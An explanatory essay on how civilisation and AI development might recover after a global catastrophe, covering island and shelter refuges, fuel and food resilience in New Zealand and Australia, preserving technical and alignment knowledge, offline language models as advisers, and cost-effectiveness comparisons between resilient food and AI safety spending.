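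If every democracy collapsed, people might invent democracy again. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. This suggested about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois in North America and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence, since it is hard to judge how democratic a past society was or whether its ideas came from elsewhere.

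OscarD's best argument is geographic, but it depends on a severe nuclear winter. After a war between Russia and NATO with little soot, China could be the country that continues AI development, which was Shulman's concern. The link between democracy and growth is also weaker for survivors than for countries inventing new technology. Survivors would mostly be copying earlier technology, which dictatorships have often done well. South Korea, for example, was still a dictatorship when Samsung began making memory chips in 1983.

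Societies have sometimes become less cruel after a catastrophe. Colin Rust, another reader of Beckstead's post, noted that the Black Death left western European peasants with higher wages and more freedom to move, and serfdom there nearly disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, though, landlords tightened their control over peasants in the following centuries. Beckstead replied that the plague came before the rapid progress of modern times, so it could not have interrupted that progress.

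A small change in values could matter as much as a change in AI risk. If a successful future after a setback is worth *v* times as much as one without it, the loss from the setback becomes (1 − *p*₁) − *r*(1 − *p*₂)*v*. With a 95% chance of recovery, and AI risk falling from 10% to 5%, the setback makes almost no difference when both futures are equally good. If the later future is 10% worse, the loss is equivalent to lowering the chance of success by about nine percentage points, and if it is 10% better, there is a gain of about the same size.

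David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, replied to OscarD that even a temporary decline in values could have permanent effects. One danger is the permanent, AI-backed dictatorship that worried Shulman. Another is that the AI's builders might give it values shaped by the crisis, and later generations might be unable to change them.

Denkenberger's concern is most serious for setbacks of about ten to forty years, which are long enough to change who leads AI development but often too short for politics to recover. If AI arrives 15 years after a nuclear war, many of the generals and officials who ran the war could still be in power, and they would decide what the AI was for. By 200 years after a collapse, several generations would have had the chance to replace emergency governments and forget old hatreds.

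## Refuges on islands and in shelters

Researchers have proposed refuges to help some people survive a catastrophe, ranging from a sealed mine that holds a hundred people to a whole island nation. A hundred survivors might be enough to prevent extinction and keep advanced AI possible, but they could not run a power station, let alone a chip plant. To shorten the delay to AI, a refuge would need millions of people and working industry.

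### Hanson's case for small refuges

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) starts with how much disasters vary in size. In data on past wars, the chance that a war kills more than *s* people is roughly proportional to *s*^−0.41. A war is therefore about 39% as likely to exceed a death toll ten times as high, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars.

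Nobody has data on disasters that kill almost everyone, so Hanson compares two assumptions. If people hardly differ in their ability to survive, a disaster either leaves many alive or kills them all, and refuges make little difference. If people differ a lot, because some live in remote places or have large stockpiles, even an enormous disaster usually leaves a few survivors. Under the second assumption, Hanson puts the chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people at about one in 500,000 a year.

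Hanson takes 100 as the smallest group that could save humanity, partly because the populations of Polynesia and the Americas each seem to descend from about 70 people. If better preparation halved that minimum, the yearly risk of extinction would fall by about 25%, since the risk scales with the minimum to the power of 0.41 and 0.5^0.41 is about 0.75.

Hanson imagines a refuge in a hidden, well-stocked set of rooms deep in a mine. Its residents would be hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a group that small could not maintain modern machines. Their descendants might take up to 20,000 years to regain today's population and productivity. Hanson calls the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 years a small matter on a cosmic scale, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent extinction. But such a refuge would do almost nothing to bring AI back sooner.

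### Beckstead's objections

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that even the benefit against extinction is small. A purpose-built refuge matters only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when outsiders could not. If those chances were 20%, 80% and 1%, for example, the refuge would make the difference in only 0.16% of futures. Beckstead's main doubt is whether the outsiders would need help.

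Many disasters are either too severe or too mild for a refuge to affect whether humanity survives. Runaway AI would probably kill the people in the refuge too, while a hurricane would leave billions of people alive outside it. For disasters between these extremes, other groups already have some protection. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with about four and a half months of food. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 peoples live with little or no outside contact and do not need modern technology.

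A pandemic is very unlikely to leave survivors only in a refuge, because an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect all of these remote peoples. Beckstead thinks a refuge might still hold the only people likely to rebuild an advanced society. That would require a disease that killed nearly everyone in industrial countries, including people on ships, at polar bases and on islands that had closed their borders.

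Mirror bacteria, which scientists warned about nine years after Beckstead's paper, are harder to dismiss. If they spread through soil and water, they could reach even people who have no contact with outsiders, and submarine crews would run out of food within months. The only survivors might then be people in a sealed shelter. They would have to grow their own food until they found a defence, which might take decades or prove impossible.

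The main problem in a nuclear winter is food. 100 people would need about 240 tonnes of wheat to live for ten years on 2,200 kilocalories a day. That is easy to store but tiny compared with the grain already in the world's silos, so a refuge could not relieve a famine. Its one advantage would be secrecy, because a hidden group could keep its own supply while people outside shared too little food among too many and might all starve. However, Beckstead points out that an armed gang could also survive by seizing a grain store.

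Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful that well-designed refuges could keep small populations alive to rebuild. Beckstead also allows that refuges might help in one way, since scattered survivors might have plenty of skills and supplies but struggle to organise them, whereas people in a refuge would have theirs in one place. A country that kept its government would have the same advantage on a far larger scale.

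### Islands that could feed themselves

The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could survive a severe loss of sunlight with their industry and institutions intact. They reduced each country's food production figure by the losses that Xia and colleagues had modelled for nuclear winters. A country passed if it could still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

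Only five of 38 island nations passed with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, the highest of the main estimates. The table also includes Indonesia, which passed only at lower soot levels.

| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | Production with 150 million tonnes of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
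| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | None (44 million too few rations) |

Boyd and Wilson compared eight islands on 13 indicators, including energy supply, manufacturing, political stability, education and military spending. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Peer review later changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.

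The average gives every indicator equal weight, so internet use counts as much as food. A high rank also shows only that a country is better placed than other islands, and it may still be unable to keep its industry going. Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target. Boyd has warned that an electromagnetic pulse aimed at Australia could damage New Zealand as well.

The same three countries rank highest for pandemics. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores Australia at 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. COVID-19 gave some support to the idea that islands can serve as pandemic refuges. Islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could best withstand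 global catastrophes.

A place can keep a disease out without being an island. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* discusses China and Western Australia, which both held off COVID-19 for about two years. But China then struggled to contain the Omicron variant. A disease that spread silently for weeks could also arrive before anyone thought of closing a border. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) left open how fast countries could close their borders, and whether a smaller island such as Tasmania would make a better refuge than a whole country.

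In their review, Jehn and colleagues found that Australia came up most often as a resilient place, but that no country was safe from every kind of catastrophe. They warn that a small group of researchers has written many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, so equally good refuges such as Uruguay may have received too little attention. Boyd co-wrote the review.

### New Zealand without imports

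New Zealand's food surplus depends on fuel that the country cannot make. Its refinery at Marsden Point closed in April 2022, and New Zealand now buys most of its fuel from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, which themselves import crude oil. In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues calculated how much diesel farmers would need to feed the population if those shipments stopped.

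| Food for the whole population | Diesel per year in a normal climate | Diesel per year with 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 5–7 million litres | 13–15 million litres |
| Potatoes | 12–22 million litres | 28–37 million litres |
| Milk | 39–52 million litres | 94–108 million litres |

The ranges allow for different distances between farms and processing plants. Growing enough wheat would take less than 0.2% of the 3.7 billion litres of diesel that New Zealand normally burns in a year. In 2022 the government planned to make fuel companies hold a 21-day stock, which would be about 213 million litres. That is enough to grow wheat for 14 years even in the severe nuclear winter, but diesel usually keeps for only six months to two years. Hospitals, lorries and repair crews would also need the fuel.

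The harder problem is that New Zealand grows little wheat. Farmers would have to plant nearly three times the present area in a normal climate and seven times in the nuclear winter. Until they did, people would depend on milk. Dairy exports alone contain more than three times the calories New Zealanders eat and would still cover their needs in the nuclear winter. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone at current production levels.

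The Iran war has already pushed the government to store more fuel. In July 2026 it opened a reserve of about 90 million litres of diesel at Marsden Point, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026). This would cover about nine days of normal use, or slightly less than a year of milk production in the severe nuclear winter. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026), the agreement runs only until August 2027, after which the supplier can gradually move unused diesel into its ordinary stocks.

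Farmers could replace the diesel with fuel made from canola, an oilseed crop. Boyd and colleagues estimate that wheat farming would need about 4,600 hectares of canola in a normal climate and 35,000 in the nuclear winter. One existing food-oil plant could handle most of the processing after some changes. In an interview with RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, the scientist Mike Joy objected that making the fuel takes as much energy as it gives back.

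Boyd and colleagues estimate that a hectare of canola yields about 1,360 litres of biodiesel and takes only 62 litres of diesel to farm. These figures leave out the energy used for fertiliser and refining, so they do not refute Joy. But even a process that yielded only as much energy as it used would be useful in an emergency if it turned New Zealand's hydroelectricity into fuel that its tractors can burn.

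### What an isolated country could keep running

Farming in New Zealand would probably continue if the government rationed fuel from the first week. The electricity supply also looks promising, because more than half of it comes from dams, which need no imported fuel. But a nuclear winter could reduce rainfall, and engineers would have to strip some power stations for parts to repair others. Australia has large reserves of coal and gas and produces more than three times the energy it uses, but it imports most of its refined fuel.

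Medicines and spare parts would be harder to replace. Jehn and colleagues expect even Australia and New Zealand to struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser. Boyd and Wilson describe how a few failures could spread. In their example, a broken component cuts power to a dairy plant, and hungry people leave the city, including the technicians who could have repaired it. They think New Zealand could end up farming at roughly an eighteenth-century level, whereas Toby Ord had written that it was hard to see why the country would not keep most of its technology.

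Neither side gives a probability. Cuba lost most of its Soviet oil and fertiliser around 1990. Its people went hungry, but its government, hospitals and universities kept working, which is some evidence for Ord's view. But Cuba could still buy some goods abroad. New Zealand could buy almost nothing if its main trading partners were starving, although Australia might help.

Universities would be easier to maintain than factories, because they mostly need teachers, buildings and modest power. New Zealand's universities would lose access to much of their data, since the country relies on just two overseas cloud hosts and four undersea cables. Governments would send many scientists and engineers to work on fuel, drugs and repairs, so AI research would be a low priority.

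Computers would run until they broke. Australia could use its few AI chips to run models it had already downloaded, perhaps as advisers to inexperienced engineers, but training a better model than those lost in the war would be very difficult.

Neither country could make new AI chips. A leading-edge plant would cost only around 1% of Australia's yearly output, but its machines, materials, design software and most of its experienced staff would have to come from abroad. A few Australian laboratories can make simple chips, which might help keep radios and power stations working.

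### Shelters with filtered air

For a pandemic, a shelter needs clean air more than thick walls. A fan draws in outside air through a filter and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through cracks rather than in. A HEPA filter stops at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to catch, which would cut exposure to airborne germs from outside more than 3,000-fold. If 1% of the incoming air slipped past the edge of the filter, the reduction would be only about 100-fold. An infected visitor could also bring the disease inside, however good the filter is.

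Private companies already sell shelters. Beckstead describes shelters from Radius Engineering, which the company says can protect 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years, including from biological attack. Another company, Vivos, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by 2012. Most buyers are families and businesses, while governments pay for bunkers to protect their own leaders.

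Philanthropists have become interested in cheaper methods that could protect many more people. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued for stockpiling reusable respirators and preparing people to filter the air in ordinary buildings. A basic air cleaner, made by taping a household fan to a box of furnace filters, costs around $100. It cleans the air already in a room but does not raise the pressure, so it protects people much less than a sealed shelter does.

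Research on refuges also depends on a few donors. GiveWell paid for Beckstead's study. Boyd and Wilson began a larger project on New Zealand's resilience with funding from the FTX Future Fund, which closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed.

A sealed shelter for a hundred people might save the species, but using filtered air to protect the workers who keep industry going would do more to shorten the delay to AI. Chip plants already have clean rooms with filtered air at raised pressure, so their staff would be most at risk at home and on the way to work. Dormitories with filtered air beside each plant would protect them, but workers at power stations, waterworks and chemical suppliers would need the same protection.

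### Refuges that would shorten the delay to AI

How much a refuge would shorten the delay depends mainly on which industries it kept. The estimates in the table are for a world where industry has collapsed everywhere outside the refuge. The first is Hanson's, the second is Rodriguez's main range for regaining industry, and the others are rough guesses.

| Refuge | Number of people | What survives | Time until advanced AI is possible again |
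|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed mine | 100 | Hunting, gathering and simple farming | Up to 20,000 years |
| Solomon Islands and Vanuatu | About 1 million | Farming, schools and local government | 100 to 3,700 years, plus time to develop chips |
| Australia and New Zealand, with industry intact | About 33 million | Power, heavy industry and universities | 50 to 150 years |
| Taiwan and South Korea, with enough food | About 75 million | Chip plants and their engineers | 10 to 40 years |

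Australia and New Zealand would not have to wait for a new industrial revolution, but they would have to build a chip industry without the foreign machines and customers that South Korea had. If they fell back to an eighteenth-century economy, their situation would be closer to the second row.

The countries most likely to have food in a nuclear winter therefore don't make chips. Jehn and colleagues suggest that Japan could also be fairly resilient because of its strong industry and stable government, but it depends on imported food, as do Taiwan and South Korea.

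Trade could make up for this. By Boyd and Wilson's figures, Australia's surplus in a severe nuclear winter would feed 85 million people, more than the 75 million who live in Taiwan and South Korea. Australia would have to find ships and fuel, and its voters would have to accept large exports during a world famine. It might also prefer to feed Indonesia, its much more populous neighbour. Even if the food arrived, the chip plants would have to replace their lost European and American suppliers, but the plants' engineers would be alive to do it, in far greater numbers than any bunker could protect.

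## Preserving technical knowledge through a collapse

Chip engineers know much that they haven't written down. If they died, survivors would have to work from records, and the length of the setback would depend partly on which records lasted and how much a reader could do with them.

A war that spared one rich country would destroy little published knowledge. CLOCKSS, an archive for scholarly publishing, keeps 61.4 million papers and 550,000 books in 12 places. The main losses would be the unpublished methods of the companies the war destroyed. In a worldwide collapse, though, all 12 sites could lose power. Older science would then survive best, because libraries hold it on paper. Many libraries stopped buying printed journals in the 2000s, and nearly all the research behind today's AI came later.

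### How storage media age

Flash memory, the kind in phones and most laptops, stores data as electric charge in cells. The charge leaks, so an unpowered drive may start losing data after a few years. Hard drives store data magnetically, which lasts longer, but their moving parts deteriorate. After decades of disuse, a hard drive might need repairs in a dust-free room before anyone could safely start it.

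The table's lifetimes for CDs, paper, archival film and glass come from *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, an online proposal to store AI safety research for later societies. They are rough and assume good storage conditions.

| Medium | Life without power | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | A few years | A working computer |
| Hard drive | Perhaps a few decades | A working computer, and possibly repairs |
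| CD | About 50 years | A CD drive and a computer |
| Acid-free paper | 500 years or more | Nothing except literacy |
| Microfilm | Centuries | A light and a magnifying lens |
| Archival film | 1,000 years or more | A lens for text, or a scanner and computer for coded data |
| Etched quartz glass | 10,000 years or more | An advanced microscope and decoding software |

Microsoft's glass plates, the longest-lasting medium, are also the hardest to read. Each can hold about 7 terabytes, but survivors would need much of modern technology to recover a word. Engraved metal is easier to read. Some readers of the proposal suggested stainless steel, though one warned that it slowly corrodes. Losing a millimetre, which hardly matters to a thick beam, would erase lettering a tenth of a millimetre deep. People also tend to melt down the more expensive metals.

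Storing text on hard drives is much cheaper than printing it. Fifty large drives, costing roughly $10,000 in total, can hold 50 million e-books, whereas the same library on paper would cost many millions of dollars. Most organisations therefore store data on hard drives and copy it to new ones every few years, which works well only while new drives are available.

Suppose someone has to copy a file every ten years, and each attempt has a 95% chance of success. After 200 years and 20 copies, the file has a 36% chance of surviving. If ten groups do this independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is almost 99%. But a blackout that left the whole world without working computers for 50 years would probably make all ten groups lose the file. Paper needs no copying, so a book forgotten in a dry cellar could outlast all the digital copies.

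### The Arctic Code Vault

The best-known archive on long-lasting film belongs to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. On 2 February 2020, GitHub took a snapshot of every active public project it hosted. It put the 21 terabytes of data on 186 reels of film, which are stored inside a mountain on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. To save space, it compressed most of the data and printed it as QR codes, the square patterns that phone cameras read. Each reel also has a guide in ordinary text, in five languages, that explains how to recover the data.

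GitHub wants the film to last 1,000 years. That figure comes from simulated ageing tests by Piql, the film's manufacturer, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive*. Such tests usually speed up chemical decay with heat. If decay doubles in speed with every 10 °C, for example, two years at 110 °C simulate about 1,000 years at 20 °C. The method is reasonable, but heat may cause different damage from slow ageing, and nobody has yet stored this film for even a century to check. Laboratory tests also don't cover floods or looting.

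Code is of little use to people without computers, who might not even know what software is. GitHub therefore added the Tech Tree, a collection of works for whoever inherits the archive. It covers software, computers and the technologies they depend on, and is mostly readable by eye, according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. The vault also holds the full text of Wikipedia and of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and the total has risen to 188 reels, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*.

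The vault would be much more useful to people rebuilding computing than to people trying to grow food. It is also almost on the other side of the world from Australia and New Zealand, whose people are the most likely to survive a nuclear winter. Without long-range ships, they could not fetch the reels.

The snapshot's date, February 2020, matters most for AI. The vault probably contains code for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI's early code for training a language model on human preferences, which became a standard alignment method. Both were public by then, but the vault predates GPT-3 and most research on aligning large models. It has few trained models, because for most projects GitHub left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes.

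### Whether alignment research would survive

MacAskill argues that alignment knowledge is fragile partly because drives decay and there are few experts. He adds that even an intact copy of an aligned AI would need working chips, an operating system and a long chain of other software. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some programs will not start until they have contacted the manufacturer's server. By the time survivors could power a data centre again, its machines would probably no longer work. The survivors would have to rebuild much of the chip industry before they could run the old AI again.

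Several readers thought this was too pessimistic. One pointed out that digital files can outlive any particular drive if they are copied to new ones. Copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing, so the files would survive if some society kept making computers and storage. This argument is convincing for a setback that lasts a few decades and that an industrial country survives, but after a worldwide collapse nobody might be able to make new drives for a century or more.

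Another reader suggested that the main ideas of AI could fit in a small book, and there is good evidence for this. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a program that trains a model with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C, or about 20 printed pages. The book would leave out much of what companies have learned about training larger models reliably, but it would save a later society decades of trying other designs.

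After a collapse, investors and historians searching for old records might even be able to read old hard drives, according to Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. The Roman scrolls from Herculaneum, which a volcano turned to charcoal in AD 79, are an encouraging precedent. In 2023, researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read words inside one of them without unrolling it.

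But the ink had survived, whereas no amount of effort can recover data from a flash drive that has lost its charge. The people with the strongest motive to search would also arrive late, after earlier survivors had stripped the data centres for copper and burned books to keep warm. Putz's argument is therefore a good reason to expect people to find and use durable records, but not to expect ordinary digital ones to last.

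Survivors could also manage without the records if they rediscovered the methods. Salib recommends considering separately whether a later society would retain alignment knowledge and whether it would rediscover it. If rediscovery is likely because alignment and AI development share many techniques, an archive would save some time but not change the outcome. An archive would matter most if alignment depended on discoveries that developers could easily miss while making AI more capable.

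Cotton-Barratt was among the readers who worried most about survivors keeping AI knowledge but losing alignment knowledge. He then wondered whether keeping the AI knowledge might help. If computing power were the main obstacle, survivors who knew how to build AI could study small models for years before they had enough chips to train dangerous ones. Experimenting on real systems might help them more than reading old papers about systems they had never seen.

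His second thought is plausible only if chip production recovers slowly and people use the time. Either way, there is more reason to archive alignment research than AI methods, because university libraries around the world already hold printed textbooks on neural networks.

### Skill that documents leave out

A complete library would still lack tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this kind of knowledge in nuclear weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains their view that some of it may be impossible to put into words, and therefore to pass on in documents.

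MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said they relied on judgement even with powerful computer simulations, because the programs simplified the physics and someone had to decide when to trust them. A recruit needed about five years of work beside experienced colleagues to become useful. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the laboratories stopped designing weapons and the last designers died, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse.

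The early history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the idea that written descriptions can't fully replace practical skill. The United States took about three years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union took four, even with a detailed description from a spy, and Britain took nearly six, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. But both countries had less money than the United States and had to build their own plutonium plants, so missing skill explains only part of the difference.

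An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* reports that the laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about the subject. They produced a credible design in less than three years. However, they never had to build it, and unlike survivors of a collapse, they had access to the laboratory's experts, who told them what the result would have been when they proposed a test.

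Manufacturing may depend more on tacit knowledge than design does. The United States last made Fogbank, a secret material in its W76 nuclear warhead, in the 1980s and decided in 2000 to restart production. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* reports that government auditors found the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that staff pieced the process together from old documents and needed a new facility. The auditors put the cost of the production problems at $69 million and the delay to the warhead programme at a year or more.

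Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, later explained that the original raw material had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The first generation of workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or mentioned it in interviews before they retired. Keeping a sample of the original raw material might have helped.

The agency replied that such problems are normal when a factory starts making a complex material. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the government only had to make the work a priority. Both replies are fair, and good records can preserve much more than Fogbank's did. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses the files of the Rocky Flats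 Plant, which made thousands of plutonium bomb cores, documented every step in detail, and closed decades ago.

So careful records can preserve a great deal of skill, but the Fogbank team also had money, modern instruments and a working industrial economy. A society rebuilding chip-making would have to solve thousands of similar problems with far fewer resources. Even Intel copies its existing plants in minute detail when it builds new ones, because its engineers cannot always tell which differences will ruin the chips. If Intel's engineers need a working plant to copy, survivors with only the manuals would probably face years of failed batches.

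### Language models as advisers

Survivors with a few working computers could also consult a language model. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can run it without an internet connection. At four bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, which a solar panel could power. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a far more expensive machine.

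A model would be most useful for finding and adapting information. Someone with a million stored books and a failing water pump may not know where to look. A model could suggest likely faults, translate a German manual, or rewrite the repair instructions to work without spare parts.

Small models are much less reliable as a store of facts. In 2024, OpenAI tested its models on short factual questions chosen to be difficult. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini only 9%. Newer small models reason far better, but a four-gigabyte file still has limited room for facts, and models often give wrong answers confidently. A wrong drug dose could kill someone, and survivors might have no doctor to notice the mistake, so they should keep reference books and check the model's answers against them. The text of English Wikipedia is about 25 gigabytes and fits easily on the same laptop.

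A model also can't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down. Fogbank's records didn't mention the impurity, so a model trained on them couldn't have identified it, although it might have suggested testing for one. The Active Site trial of AI help for laboratory novices is another reason to doubt how much models would help. The models it tested are now out of date, but people using newer ones would still need practice to weld a pipe or set a bone.

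The hardware would not last long. If 1,000 laptops failed at a steady 10% a year, about 120 would still work after 20 years and five after 50. The real numbers would probably be lower because electronics fail faster as they age, although people could keep some laptops running with salvaged parts. Offline models could therefore help one generation of survivors, who should use them to train teachers and write paper manuals before the laptops fail.

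Model weights stored on archival film could help much later generations and shorten the delay to AI directly, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A computer that performs 100 billion operations a second could run an eight-billion-weight model at about six words or word fragments a second, if it had enough memory. Meta used about 7 × 10^23 operations to train a model of that size in 2024, which would take the same computer more than 200,000 years. A society that found the film could have a useful AI system generations before it could train its own, if the film also included instructions for running it.

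### Records that are cheap enough to make now

Knowledge of farming, clean water and medicine should be stored on paper, because survivors will need it immediately and may have no electricity. Dartnell's *The Knowledge* is a one-volume guide to rebuilding. At $20 each, 10,000 copies would cost $200,000, and libraries in Australia, New Zealand and southern South America would be good places to keep them. Stocking libraries with the book is probably the best use of a small budget, since it would help after almost any collapse.

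Nobody will need alignment research until computers have been rebuilt, so coded film is a good way to store it, even though the film can only be read with a computer. If the field's whole literature came to 10,000 papers of 20 pages each, the plain text would take up about 0.6 gigabytes. Archival film costs roughly $30 a gigabyte, so the film for each copy would cost less than $20. A hundred copies would be affordable even with generous allowances for printing, diagrams and storage. A printed selection of the best 3,000 pages would cost about $150 at five cents a page, and would be a sensible backup in case the research was needed before scanners were available to read the film.

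Many scattered copies are a better way to preserve knowledge than a single vault. *About the EA Archive* describes a project that applies this principle by asking people around the world to keep copies of writings from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. If each paper or film copy has only a 1% chance of surviving and being found, 300 independent copies give about a 95% chance that at least one is. The same number of copies on hard drives would be much less safe, since they would all fail within a few decades.

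Saving offline copies of Wikipedia, repair manuals and a small language model costs even less, because people can use laptops they already own. These copies would help for years rather than centuries, but most survivors would starve or learn to farm within that time.

Preserving the skill of making leading-edge chips is much harder to justify. Manufacturers guard their recipes, the machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and a society recovering from a collapse would be too poor to use either for generations. An older process would be a better choice. A manufacturer could deposit the full recipe for chips it stopped making decades ago, with sample chips, videos of technicians at work and sealed jars of the raw materials.

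## Food and power resilience compared with AI safety spending

Refuges and records would help people rebuild after a collapse, but emergency food might prevent one and keep chip engineers alive. Two papers compare spending on resilience with spending on AI safety, which is research to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers disasters that stop electricity and industry. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) considers disasters that ruin harvests, mainly by blocking sunlight. Both conclude that the first money spent on resilience would almost certainly do more for humanity's long-term future than the same amount added to AI safety.

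### Emergency food and life without electricity

In a nuclear winter, countries outside the war would still have most of their factories and fuel, which they could use to make food without sunlight. Factories can turn wood and crop waste into sugar, and bacteria that feed on natural gas can produce protein. Among other resilient foods, seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and crops could still grow in simple greenhouses in the tropics. The proposal is to spend up to about $100 million on research, pilot plants and government plans, and to build most of the production capacity after the catastrophe. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would cost far more, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished today.

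Electricity could fail because of a solar storm, a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions or a pandemic that kept workers at home. Protecting the American grid against storms and pulses alone would cost about $20 billion, and protecting every country's grid about $100 billion. The 2021 paper therefore proposes a cheap fallback. For $5 million, governments could set up ten shortwave radio stations that reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers with backup power, each connected to a laptop and printer. About 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles. The receivers would print instructions for cleaning water, making farm tools and converting cars into carts for horses or cattle. About $25 million more would pay for testing the instructions on untrained people and planning where city dwellers should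 go.

Emergency food is the only one of the two kinds of preparation that would do much to shorten the delay to AI. Radios and ox carts would save lives after a worldwide blackout, but chip plants still could not run until power returned.

### How the models work

Both models multiply four numbers: the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the number of years the preparations stay useful, the share of humanity's long-term potential that the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss that the preparations would prevent. They then divide the result by the cost to get the benefit per dollar. The full models use a range for each input and draw 32,000 random combinations.

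Each paper has two versions. One uses Denkenberger's inputs together with answers from a survey or poll. The other uses inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, a co-author then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The table gives the average inputs for the largest catastrophes, and the published results.

| | Food, with survey | Food, Sandberg | Electricity, with poll | Electricity, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
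| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparations last | 20 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Potential lost in a catastrophe | 42% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Share of the loss prevented | 30% | 20% | 40% | 3% |
| All four multiplied together | 1.5% | 0.53% | 0.48% | 0.004% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Average benefit per dollar, compared with AI safety | 20 times | 10 times | 100 times | 0.2 times |
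| Chance that the last dollar does more than AI safety | 84% | 93% | 88% | 50% |

The published results also include smaller disasters that cut food or industrial output by about 10%. These account for roughly half the benefit in the survey and poll versions, but very little of it in Sandberg's version.

The yearly chance of nuclear war in the survey version comes from a study of how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch missiles. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered its estimate because no such war has happened since 1975. The 42% and 30% come from a survey sent to 32 researchers on global catastrophes, only eight of whom replied. The 16% and 40% for electricity come from a poll at Effective Altruism Global 2018, a conference in San Francisco. After a presentation on the subject, audience members chose between broad ranges such as 1–10% and 10–100%. Half chose 10–100%,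 which the model counts as 30%.

To estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety research, the food model assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous AI arrives, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of AI catastrophes. After adjustments for diminishing returns and for the extra people each researcher attracts, one more researcher would prevent about 0.02% of AI catastrophes over a career that costs $6 million. With AI risk at about 5%, this comes to roughly $600,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. On Sandberg's figures, emergency food achieves the same reduction for about $8,000.

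By that arithmetic, food is about 75 times as good as AI safety, but the published ratio is only 10. That ratio compares averages over thousands of random draws, and a few draws in which AI safety does extremely well probably raised its average. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the probabilities in the last row more reliable than the ratios.

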